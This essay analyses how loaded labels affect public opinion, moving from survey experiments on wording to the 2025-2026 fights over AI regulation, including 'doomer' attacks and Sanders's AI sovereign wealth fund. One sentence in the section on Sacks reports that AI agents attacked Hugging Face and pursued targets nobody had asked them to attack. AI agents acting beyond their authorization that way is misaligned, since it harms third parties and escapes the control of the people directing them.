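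The poll's results support that advice. Support for the Green New Deal fell from 48 to 32 percent after interviewers said that it could cost $93 trillion and would not stop climate change. Support for Medicare for All fell from 41 to 34 percent after a warning about doctor shortages and longer waits. The interviewers asked the same people before and after presenting one side's claims, instead of splitting the sample, so some respondents may have given the answer that seemed expected.

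The Tarrance poll and the Ozer experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest. The poll measured which side people preferred, while the experiments measured views on particular programs. Calling liberals socialist may well make people less likely to prefer their side without making anyone want to cancel Social Security. Both results are also imprecise enough to be consistent with a small drop in support. The first Ozer study is better evidence about policies because it included questions about specific ones.

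The Tarrance interviewers also asked what "socialism" meant, which helps show what people might associate with a proposal called socialist. About 28 percent mentioned government control and a loss of freedom, 6 percent mentioned communism or Russia, and 4 percent mentioned higher taxes. Another 14 percent gave a favorable answer, such as taking care of everyone. The most common answer was still the complaint that the AMA made in 1949.

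### "Welfare", "death tax", "Obamacare" and "global warming"

Americans were much less likely to support more spending on aid to the poor when it was called "welfare". Since 1984, the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, has asked a random half of its respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and the other half the same question about "assistance to the poor". *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) compiled 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 interviews. The share who answered "too little" averaged 44 percentage points lower for "welfare", and the gap was never smaller than 38 points.

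Most of the other name changes in the same survey had far smaller effects. It made almost no difference whether interviewers said "foreign aid" or "assistance to other countries", or whether they said "the military, armaments and defense" or "national defense".

"Welfare" is probably different because the two phrases don't describe quite the same thing. "Welfare" brings to mind particular programs and their reputation for waste and fraud, while the other phrase names the people who need help. In June 2024 YouGov compared two more similar phrases, asking half of 1,105 people about "government welfare" and half about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. Many of the questions named the recipients, such as veterans, the elderly or people who are poor, so both groups were picturing the same people. YouGov asked different questions twenty years later, so this doesn't overturn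 the older result, but it suggests that much of the earlier difference came from the words "the poor".

Republicans popularized "death tax" as a name for the estate tax on large inheritances, and many people think the phrase turned the public against it. Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008) disputes this with an experiment from the National Election Studies, a major academic survey. In 2002, 72 percent favored repealing the "estate tax" and 75 percent favored repealing the "death tax", so most people opposed the tax under either name. In 1935, long before the slogan was popular, 52 percent of Americans surveyed by Fortune magazine said there should be no limit on what a person could inherit.

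A later experiment found a clearer effect. Eric Schoenberg, who belongs to a group of wealthy people who defend the estate tax, described the experiment in HuffPost. He and a colleague asked 1,241 people about the tax under one of five names, and "death tax" got significantly less support than the others. They also told about half of the people that only the richest 0.1 percent paid the tax. More than half of that group supported it, compared with a quarter of the rest. A hostile name may hurt a policy most when people don't know whom it affects.

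"Obamacare" began as a hostile name for the Affordable Care Act, though Obama later used it himself. In November 2013, when the website for buying insurance was failing, Gallup gave four random groups of more than 1,700 people different descriptions of the law. Gallup's *What's in a Name?* reports 45 percent approval for the "Affordable Care Act" and 38 percent for "Obamacare". MPR News' *'Obamacare' or 'Affordable Care Act'?* (2013) reports that in a Fox News poll two months earlier, the law's unfavorable rating differed by 5 points between the two names, and by 8 points among Republicans.

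A CNBC poll from the same autumn helps explain these gaps. Talking Points Memo's *Poll* reports that 46 percent opposed "Obamacare" and 37 percent opposed the "Affordable Care Act", but support was also higher for "Obamacare", by 29 percent to 22. Thirty percent didn't know what the Affordable Care Act was, while only 12 percent didn't know what Obamacare was. People could tell from the nickname whose law it was, and they took sides, as expected with a party cue. Opponents still outnumbered supporters by similar margins, 17 points for "Obamacare" and 15 for the "Affordable Care Act". In a later Morning Consult experiment, 80 percent of Republicans strongly disapproved of "Obamacare", compared with about 60 percent for the "Affordable Care Act", according to NPR Illinois (2017).

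The evidence on "global warming" is about belief more than policy. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, gave 2,267 people one name or the other and asked whether the phenomenon was real. Among Republicans, 44 percent said yes to "global warming" and 60 percent to "climate change". Democrats gave much the same answers to both, and the gap among all respondents was only about 6 points. The rest of the question also differed, because the "global warming" version asked whether the world's temperature had been going up and the "climate change" version asked whether it had been changing, which is an easier claim to accept.

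Soutter and Mottus later repeated the study in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*. Singal, a journalist who wrote about the replication for the British Psychological Society, concluded that word choice will rarely shift beliefs on such a contentious issue. He suggested that words matter less once people have tied an opinion to their political identity. Schuldt and Schwarz also ran a study with another colleague that did ask about policy. Republicans were less willing to limit emissions to reduce "global warming" when they had just been asked whether they believed in it, according to the University of Florida. The name's effect on policy views therefore depended on what people had just been thinking about.

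### "Death panels"

The debate over the Affordable Care Act shows the effect of politicians repeating a loaded word to the whole country, whereas survey experiments measure the effect of a pollster saying it once.

On August 7, 2009, Sarah Palin, the former Republican governor of Alaska, wrote that Obama's health plan would create a "death panel" of officials to decide who was worthy of care. The claim was false, but Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel note that a week later 86 percent of Americans had heard it and 30 percent believed it. In early 2012, 36 percent still thought the resulting law would let a government panel make decisions about end-of-life care for people on Medicare.

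Its effect on support for the law is less clear. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins compared senators' arguments with the reasons ordinary people gave pollsters, in their own words, for supporting or opposing reform. If the senators were persuading the public, a new argument in the Senate should have shown up later in people's answers. According to The Incidental Economist's *Talking about Obamacare*, politicians' arguments varied a good deal over the period, while the public's reasons stayed much the same and opinion moved only gradually.

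Hopkins pointed out in Good Authority's *The Exaggerated Life of "Death Panels"* (2012) that opponents were already talking about cost and the role of government in July 2009, before Palin's post. But he also found that opponents picked up words such as "cost" after Republicans used them, and that supporters picked up "affordable" from Democrats. Russell Sage Foundation's *Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* quotes his conclusion that politicians' rhetoric was more likely to change the reasons people gave for their opinion of the law than the opinion itself.

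*Responsive partisanship*, a study of the Clinton and Obama health plans, finds by contrast that support rose and fell modestly with what politicians were saying. Stable reasons also don't prove that labels have no effect. By 2009 Americans had been hearing for decades that government would control their doctors, so opponents may have already held a view that earlier campaigns had helped create. Hopkins's evidence is strong against the idea that one new phrase changed public opinion in August 2009, but it can't measure the effect of sixty years of repetition.

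### How much a name can change

The experiments are easier to compare once we see what else changed along with the name.

| Names compared | What people judged | Effect of the first name | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" | Whether spending is too low | 44 points fewer said yes | Only one names the recipients |
| "Global warming" and "climate change" | Whether it is real | 16 points fewer Republicans said yes | "Going up" or "changing" |
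| "Obamacare" and "Affordable Care Act" | Approval of the law | 7 points lower (Gallup) | Only one names a politician |
| "Death tax" and "estate tax" | Repeal of the tax | 3 points more for repeal (2002) | Nothing obvious |
| "Socialist countries" and "capitalist countries" | Support for three welfare policies | 0.03 points lower out of 7 | Nothing obvious, but no group without a label |

When researchers keep the policy the same and change only how it sounds, support changes by between zero and about 7 points. The effects are larger when the wording also adds information or changes the question. This may be why opponents prefer names that include a claim. People learn from "Obamacare" whose plan it is, and from "compulsory health insurance", the phrase AMA allies in Congress used most, that they will have no choice.

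A shift of a few percentage points can still decide a close vote, and the typical effect probably understates what a label could do to a new proposal. Researchers have mostly tested names for policies Americans already know, and in theory labels should matter more for unfamiliar ones. But the experiments may also overstate the effect, because respondents usually hear one name and no reply. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, most of which used messages longer than a label. On average, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes, but the effects were small when people heard competing frames, and effects on behavior were negligible. Organized opposition to a label should therefore weaken its effect considerably, as the unions may have done for Medicare in 1965. Truman's plan had union support too, but its backers had far less money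 than the AMA.

Names can keep their associations for many years. The "welfare" gap was about as wide in 2004 as in 1985, and more than a decade after Gallup's experiment, the law was still rated better as the "Affordable Care Act" than as "Obamacare", according to Navigator Research's *The Affordable Care Act Remains Widely Favorable*. The law became more popular anyway. On Gallup's usual wording, which mentions both the act and Obama, approval rose from 41 percent in November 2013 to a record 57 percent in November 2025, as Semafor's *Obamacare more popular with Americans than ever, poll finds* (2025) reports. Whatever people learned from living with the law over those twelve years raised approval by 16 points, more than twice the difference its nickname had made.

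Events may also weaken a name's effect. In the General Social Survey, more people wanted to spend money on "halting the rising crime rate" than on "law enforcement", by 12 points or more in most years up to 1994. The gap shrank to about 5 points by 2004, after crime had fallen for much of the 1990s. Smith suggests this was because more people had realized crime was no longer rising, though he says there is no easy way to test this.

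Most of these surveys recorded the answer within moments of the label, so it is much harder to say how long the effect lasts. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, followed people over time in an experiment on health care policy and let them choose what to read, as they would in ordinary life. People kept the view they had formed from the first frame they saw and resisted later frames, rather than drifting back to their old opinions. If labels work the same way, the first name people hear for an unfamiliar bill could matter more than any later one.

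## The record of "doomer" and related labels in AI politics

Most of those experiments tested names for policies, whereas "doomer" is a name for people, and the first people called doomers had nothing to do with AI.

### Where the word came from

In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected oil to run short and industrial society to collapse. Around 2018 the word spread with an internet cartoon of a gloomy young man, and people soon applied it to anyone who thought it was too late to stop climate change. People also used it for many other kinds of political pessimism. A profile in The New Republic used "doomer vision" for the outlook of the venture capitalist David Sacks and his circle, who were angry about homelessness and crime policy in American cities. Sacks later became the most prominent person to use the word against AI safety campaigners.

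AI researchers supplied part of the vocabulary. They had long asked one another for their "p(doom)", a half-joking name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. "Socialized medicine" has a similar history, since reformers called for "socialized" care before the AMA used the word to attack them.

Critics were using "doomer" about AI by the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when an open letter had already called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, complained in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that respected newspapers were making "AI Doomerism" mainstream. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* applied the word to people whose ideas had spread through letters calling for a pause. It acknowledged that they might have reached their conclusions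 in good faith, but argued that others were exploiting them.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors, and spent the first year of President Trump's second term as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, sets out his four reasons:

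- The leading models performed about equally well, so no single one was running away from the rest.
- Open-source models, which anyone can download, offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost.
- Many specialized applications would share the work, so one superintelligence would not capture all the value.
- Models still needed people to prompt them and check their output, and could not set their own goals.

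Here "doomer" mainly named a forecast, and Sacks argued against that forecast on its merits. Later events have weakened his last reason the most. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack.

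By November 2025 Sacks had turned from the forecast to the people who paid for it, writing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. Weiss-Blatt put the total at more than $1 billion. About two years earlier, in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", she had counted half a billion dollars since 2014.

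Sacks used this finding about funding to make a much bigger claim about public opinion. The billion dollars paid for research into the risk as well as for warnings about it. He cited a survey as evidence that the warnings had worked: 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm.

He cited the same survey in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. But Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, quotes him as saying there that optimism about AI was lower in Western countries generally. A small circle of donors is unlikely to have caused a mood that so many countries share. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, made another objection to Roytburg. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction.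 If the donors had created the public's distrust, people should worry about extinction too.

At Davos, Sacks warned of a "fit of pessimism" and gave as examples the spread of state AI laws and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had also called for limits on data centers the month before. "Pessimism" is gentler than "doomer" and covers far more people, including people who just don't want a data center next door.

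### What set off the wave of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after six weeks. He had spent nearly three years at OpenAI before that. He accused both companies of recklessness and warned that AI able to improve itself could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Within two days, Stauffer (2026) questioned his motives in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk above 10 percent within ten years.

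On September 11, Sacks and his co-hosts spent much of an *All-In* episode describing the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). They suggested it was a "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source models (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

Amodei published his essay the next day, so the accusation of a psyop came before the document that many later commentators attacked. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Leading Democrats, including Barack Obama, took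 up the issue less than two months before the midterm elections.

Trump responded on September 14 with a burst of social media posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He compared the fears to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

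Conservative columnists joined in over the same few days. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, wrote that "the AI doomer hype machine" had gone into overdrive. Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, suggested that AI companies wanted government to protect them as a cartel. Writing in the magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group founded in 1958, Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were an excuse for global control.

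So the wave was mainly a response to warnings from inside AI companies, whereas the AMA was attacking a particular bill. Many critics found the timing suspicious. The Patriot Post's *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026) pointed out that Kamala Harris had once insisted the United States remain the leader in AI and now wanted to slow AI down. The election probably explains some of the Democrats' enthusiasm, but the July attack and the faster progress that Amodei describes are a simpler explanation for the warnings. According to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The Patriot Post inferred coordination from Democrats making similar points at the same time, but politicians also do this without coordinating when they read the same news.

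### Temperament, motive and loyalty

The labels fall into three groups, according to what they attack.

| Target | Labels | Example | What a listener who accepts the label will doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | "Doomer", "panic", "pessimism", "Luddite" | Sacks on forecasts of runaway AI, August 2025 | That the danger is real |
| Motive | "Doomer Industrial Complex", "psyop", "cartel", "regulatory capture" | Pinsker on Amodei's plan, September 2026 | That the people giving the warning mean it |
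| Loyalty | "Useful idiocy", helping China | The Patriot Post on Sanders's Chinese guests, September 2026 | That slowing down would be good for the United States |

Labels for temperament don't have to be rude. An essay from the Social Science Research Council linked the "AI doomer scenario" to ancient beliefs about the end of the world. It concluded that the warnings matter less for policy than "as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". This treats a forecast as a symptom, much as Edelman described. But a forecast can resemble an old myth and still be correct. The Patriot Post called people who gave such warnings "Cassandras", although Cassandra's prophecies were true in the myth.

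The attacks on temperament and on motive can't both be true of the same person, because a doomer believes the warning and someone running a hoax does not. They could be true of different members of a coalition, which was roughly Big Technology's argument. The critics also disagreed about what regulation would do. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A day later Pinsker wrote that the rules would make the same companies a "government-protected, legally-insulated cartel". Each listener can accept whichever claim they find more plausible, without reconciling them.

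Critics of Amodei's essay mostly attacked his motives, perhaps because "doomer" is a poor fit for a man who runs one of the largest AI companies. The theory that such attacks aim to discredit the speaker would predict this, because critics can easily suggest that a campaigner is unstable but would find it easier to suggest that a chief executive has a financial motive.

Attacks on loyalty come closest to the AMA's remark about "followers of the Moscow party line". Trump said of the supposed conspiracy against AI that "the only one that is happy about it is China". When Sanders invited two Chinese AI scholars to the Capitol, the Patriot Post called it "useful idiocy", a phrase that recalls the Cold War insult "useful idiot". But Trump and Sacks mostly say that China would benefit if American companies slowed down, whereas the AMA suggested that health insurance came from Moscow.

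That argument is serious, whatever its tone. Sacks told Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Amodei also writes that verifying other countries' compliance would be hard, but he thinks governments should try. In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. By that estimate, the 90-day government review of new models that the White House was considering at about that time could use up between a third and a half of the lead. This assumes that all progress stops during the review, but companies could keep working on their next models. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected, Basu reports.

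### Where the critics have a point

Some safety groups share a few large funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn, the movement's most influential donors, were also early investors in Anthropic. Critics therefore say that these donors fund campaigns for rules that would favor a company they invested in. The campaigns are also more organized than a worried public would be on its own. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* reports that the nonprofits ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation have worked with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence.

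Donors pay for some journalism too. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calculates that the Tarbell Center, which funds reporting on AI, gave journalists an average of more than $7,600 per article. That would be a reason to read the articles carefully, but it doesn't show that the grants changed the journalists' conclusions.

The charge of regulatory capture is plausible because safety teams and audits cost a giant company a small share of its revenue but could put a startup out of business. Rules could also slow the cheap open-source models that compete with paid ones. A general slowdown might preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

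But Altman and Musk welcomed the plan, even though they run rivals that it might leave stuck behind Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would also put its heaviest duties on the largest developers and leave most startups alone. Neither point rules out a weaker version of the charge, because the established companies could all gain if the rules kept newcomers out. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back, so "cartel" is a hostile word for a real feature of his proposal, as "compulsory" was for Truman's.

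Sacks challenged the companies' sincerity by saying they didn't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to those that didn't, which is the usual reason for having a rule. Anthropic has committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but that isn't the same as slowing down.

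Strom objected that the AI companies would fund their own regulator. The same worry applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers pay for their own audits, and to financial auditing, where companies have long paid the firms that check their books.

Forecasts of disaster are also disputed. Strom thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is "vanishingly small", while Hubinger puts it above 10 percent within a decade. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but calls the September alarm "absurd and irresponsible". Strom also accepts that some of the dangers are real and would make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Senator Van Hollen's AI safety plan includes liability too. People who use the label "doomer" may therefore support some of the same measures as the people they apply it to.

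### Replies and counter-labels

Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, answered Sacks by stressing its optimism. A spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human life and that AI could do the same, but also posed unprecedented risks. Adelstein answered the point about money by saying that when some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, "that isn't an argument against it". He also described the movement as more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest.

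Amodei writes that Anthropic has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. His essay opens with AI's possible benefits, including cures for most major diseases, and he says the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense at the time. He may begin this way to show that he is not a doomer, or because he believes in the benefits, which he has written about for years. Some of his allies find this tiresome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei "feels obligated" to start with AI's great potential.

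Other supporters accept the name. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who expects AI to end in catastrophe, hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*. This makes "doomer" less useful as an insult against him, just as "socialist" became less useful against Sanders because he called himself a democratic socialist, but it also confirms to listeners that doomers exist.

People on both sides of the argument about AI regulation use similar labels for rich technologists. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attacked Sacks from the right, saying of the administration that "the tech bros are out of control" and complaining of a "technocratic oligarchy" (quoted by the blog emptywheel, 2025). In September 2026 Pinsker called the executives who wanted regulation "AI oligarchs", and Bolt's headline called them "Big AI".

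Critics can also use the accusation of self-interest to argue for stronger rules. Karpf distrusts Amodei about as much as the conservative columnists do, but he concludes that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself. He can agree with Sacks that the motive is self-interest and still want the opposite policy.

### How far the labels have spread

"Doomer" has spread well beyond the critics who first applied it to AI. Bove, a reporter, refers to "the so-called AI doomer mindset" in a news article, although the words he quotes from Sacks are about pessimism. Aventine, a nonprofit that writes about technology, headlined its *Newsletter / Issue No. 63* "AI Doomerism Has Gone Mainstream". Even Amodei uses "doomerism", in quotation marks, for what people accuse him of.

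It is less clear that Sacks's longer phrase, "Doomer Industrial Complex", has spread beyond his friends. TWiST Ticker used it as a headline without quotation marks, but that newsletter belongs to a show hosted by Jason Calacanis, Sacks's co-host on *All-In*. The conservative articles by Strom, Pinsker and Bolt appeared on HotAir, PJ Media and Townhall, which all belong to Townhall Media. The three writers may have reached similar views separately, but their articles are weaker evidence of a wide movement than three from unrelated publishers would be.

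These examples show that people use the labels and what they use them against, but they can't show how common the labels are or whether they change anyone's mind. Anyone who looks for hostile uses of a word will find some, so measuring frequency would take a systematic count in news coverage and the Congressional Record, like the one Alsan and Neberai made of opponents' phrases in the debate over Truman's plan.

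### How the users compare with the AMA

The people who use the label "doomer" have no organization like the AMA, which had members in nearly every town, could charge them all a levy, and hired one firm to write its message. Sacks and his co-hosts have a podcast and a network of investors, and the columnists write for their own readers.

The people using these labels do, however, have the president on their side. In 1949 doctors were attacking a White House plan, but in 2026 many of the attacks came from the White House or people close to it. Sacks co-chairs Trump's science council, and his co-host David Friedberg is a member. This gives the labels an audience that the AMA had to pay to reach, but it also ties them to Trump and the Republican Party.

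Both sides are well funded. Sacks backs a midterm campaign with more than $100 million, while the donors Weiss-Blatt tracks have given more than $1 billion over about a decade, much of it for research. The AMA's opponents had far less money. In Alsan and Neberai's model, the gap in messages between the two sides moves opinion, so heavy spending by both could leave opinion roughly unchanged.

The AMA also relied on doctors to hand out its pamphlets, and patients knew and often trusted these doctors. Roytburg describes AI as one of the least trusted technologies, so its investors are poorly placed to persuade people that there is nothing to fear. Trump may be more persuasive, but mainly with people who already support him.

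The biggest difference is that doctors presented a more united front than AI companies have. Doctors had disagreed about health insurance in the 1910s, but by 1949 the AMA could present organized medicine as solidly opposed to Truman's plan. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for more oversight, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips AI runs on, called the risks overblown. Huang's position fits his company's interests, since a slower build-out would probably mean fewer chip sales. Stocks slipped that Monday on the prospect of a slowdown. The administration was also divided, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

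If AI politics followed the health care precedent, people with a financial stake would do most of the labeling. The investors and Nvidia fit that pattern, though Huang's complaint was about alarmism in general. The developers don't fit it, because their employees and executives gave many of the warnings, and neither do the columnists, who have no obvious stake in AI. Most of the columnists' complaints were about Democrats, a pattern that looks more like the Republican primaries of 2007 than the doctors' campaign of 1949.

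### "Alarmist" and the climate debate

Climate politics is a closer precedent than health insurance in several ways. "Alarmist", like "doomer", is a label for people who predict a disaster and want government to regulate an industry to prevent it. Opponents of climate rules have also accused scientists of exaggerating to win funding and said that the rules would help China. The fossil fuel industry split too, with BP and Shell leaving the Global Climate Coalition, the main business group opposed to climate rules, in the late 1990s.

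Trump wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the same ones who said climate change would (Eastman, 2026, *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*). For people who already think climate change is a hoax, the comparison extends their dislike of climate warnings to AI warnings without any discussion of AI. It should make people who think climate scientists were right more receptive to AI warnings.

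In a 2015 review of labels in the climate debate, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman argued that names such as "alarmist" and "denier" can polarize the debate further and distract from people's reasons for their views. AI politics doesn't yet have an insult as established as "denier" for people who dismiss the danger. "Accelerationist", the nearest equivalent, began as a name some of them chose for themselves.

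The climate and AI debates differ most in their evidence. Scientists have measured global warming for decades and overwhelmingly agree that people are causing it. Nobody has seen AI cause a catastrophe on the scale Coxon fears, and informed people disagree enormously about how likely one is. "Doomer" is therefore harder to refute with data than "alarmist" is. But an AI accident could change minds in a week, while the climate changes too slowly for most people to notice from year to year.

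The climate debate also shows how a technical question can become a test of party loyalty. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about global warming much less in the late 1980s than they do now. Labels can't have caused all of that change, since party leaders also took opposing positions on costly policies. Basu reports that people inside AI companies now fear the public will come to see warnings about catastrophe as anti-Trump politics. Trump's posts encouraged that view, but Republicans such as DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley had already called for limits on AI.

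## The record of "socialism" as a label for AI proposals

The closest equivalent to "socialized medicine" in AI politics is "socialism", which critics have used mostly against plans for government to own part of the AI industry. Prominent uses of it against safety rules are hard to find, even though Republicans spent much of 2026 calling Democrats socialists and communists.

### Half of the AI industry

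On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies. It would place the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government, like those of Norway and Alaska. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, give the main terms:

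- *The tax.* AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off the AI part first.
- *Control.* A commission of seven would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that it thought would hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.
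- *The payout.* Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, at first on payments to everyone and later on things like health care and housing. The fund could not sell its shares or bail out an AI company.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could soon pay each American more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $350 billion a year, which he says would come from dividends. The other shareholders would presumably receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies don't yet make a profit.

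"Socialism" describes Sanders's bill more accurately than "socialized medicine" described Truman's plan, because the bill would make the government the largest shareholder in much of the AI industry. The bill is also partly a safety measure, because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A critic who calls it socialist could be objecting to public ownership, to the public's power to slow AI, or to Sanders himself.

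### What the critics said

Sanders announced the plan at the start of June, and David Sacks responded on X on June 5. According to New Kerala's *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'* (2026), Sacks opened by saying he was "no fan of socialism or arbitrary confiscations of wealth" but could see why the proposal "resonates". He blamed its appeal on the heads of AI companies, who had kept predicting huge job losses. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that Sacks could "almost support" the plan as a punishment for those predictions.

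After mentioning socialism, Sacks wrote mostly about surveillance. He warned that a government that owned AI could rewrite history, enforce political conformity and make services depend on approved behavior. He said this would result in a "CCP-style social credit system", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. So he used "socialism" to show which side he was on, and relied on the more specific fear of surveillance to persuade people.

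Other critics relied more on the label. Marc Hyden, in the R Street Institute's *Sanders' Soviet approach to AI a failure in-the-making* (2026), called democratic socialism a "rebrand" of communism and noted that Sanders had honeymooned in the Soviet Union in 1988. He also argued that Soviet central planning had left the country far behind in computing. The comparison is loose, since Sanders's commission would vote shares in companies that still had private owners and had to win customers. But one commission with half the votes in every large AI company could easily weaken the competition among them.

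In the New York Post article *Socialists want to turn AI into a $7B slush fund*, Moynihan (2026) called Sanders a "socialist wacko" and understated the size of his fund by a factor of a thousand. She also described an alternative from the investor Brad Gerstner, in which AI companies would voluntarily give up much smaller stakes for the government to distribute. She wrote that its backers were selling it as "a capitalist response to a socialist solution". The AMA had likewise offered private insurance as the American alternative to Truman's plan.

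Several critics attacked the bill without calling it socialism. The Center Square, a news service, quoted the economist Phillip Magness, who expected companies to move abroad. It also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the approach "absolutely nutty" because the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating companies it partly owned. Socialists also criticized the plan. The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) called it "a state bailout of the AI monopolies".

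The label also appeared in ordinary news reporting. Quartz described Sanders's plan as "more socialist-leaning" than the administration's, and the trade publication Broadband Breakfast ran the headline *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). This is weak evidence that critics got others to adopt the label, because reporters could have chosen these words on their own for a self-described socialist's ownership plan.

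Sacks's choice of words is more informative. In January 2026 he cited Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers as an example of "pessimism". When Sanders proposed public ownership five months later, Sacks mentioned socialism. The same critic used a different label for the same politician when the type of policy changed. Two remarks can't establish a rule, but they are what we would expect if the "socialism" label depends on whether a proposal involves public ownership.

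### A Republican president who takes stakes

The government's purchase of part of Intel, the chipmaker, is a better test, because nobody involved called himself a socialist. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $11.1 billion in grants and pledges into a stake of about 10 percent. Condon (2025), in *Republicans discover socialism isn't so bad when they do it*, collected the reactions:

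- Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, reasoned from a definition. If socialism means government ownership of the means of production, he asked, wouldn't owning part of Intel "be a step toward socialism?"
- Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, called the deal "a paradigm shift towards socialism".
- Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said he couldn't see how it fitted with "true free-market capitalism".
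- Sanders approved, because taxpayers deserved a return on their money.

At least two prominent conservatives applied the label "socialism" to their own party's president when he bought shares in a company, though many other Republicans kept quiet. So the word isn't only a way to attack Democrats.

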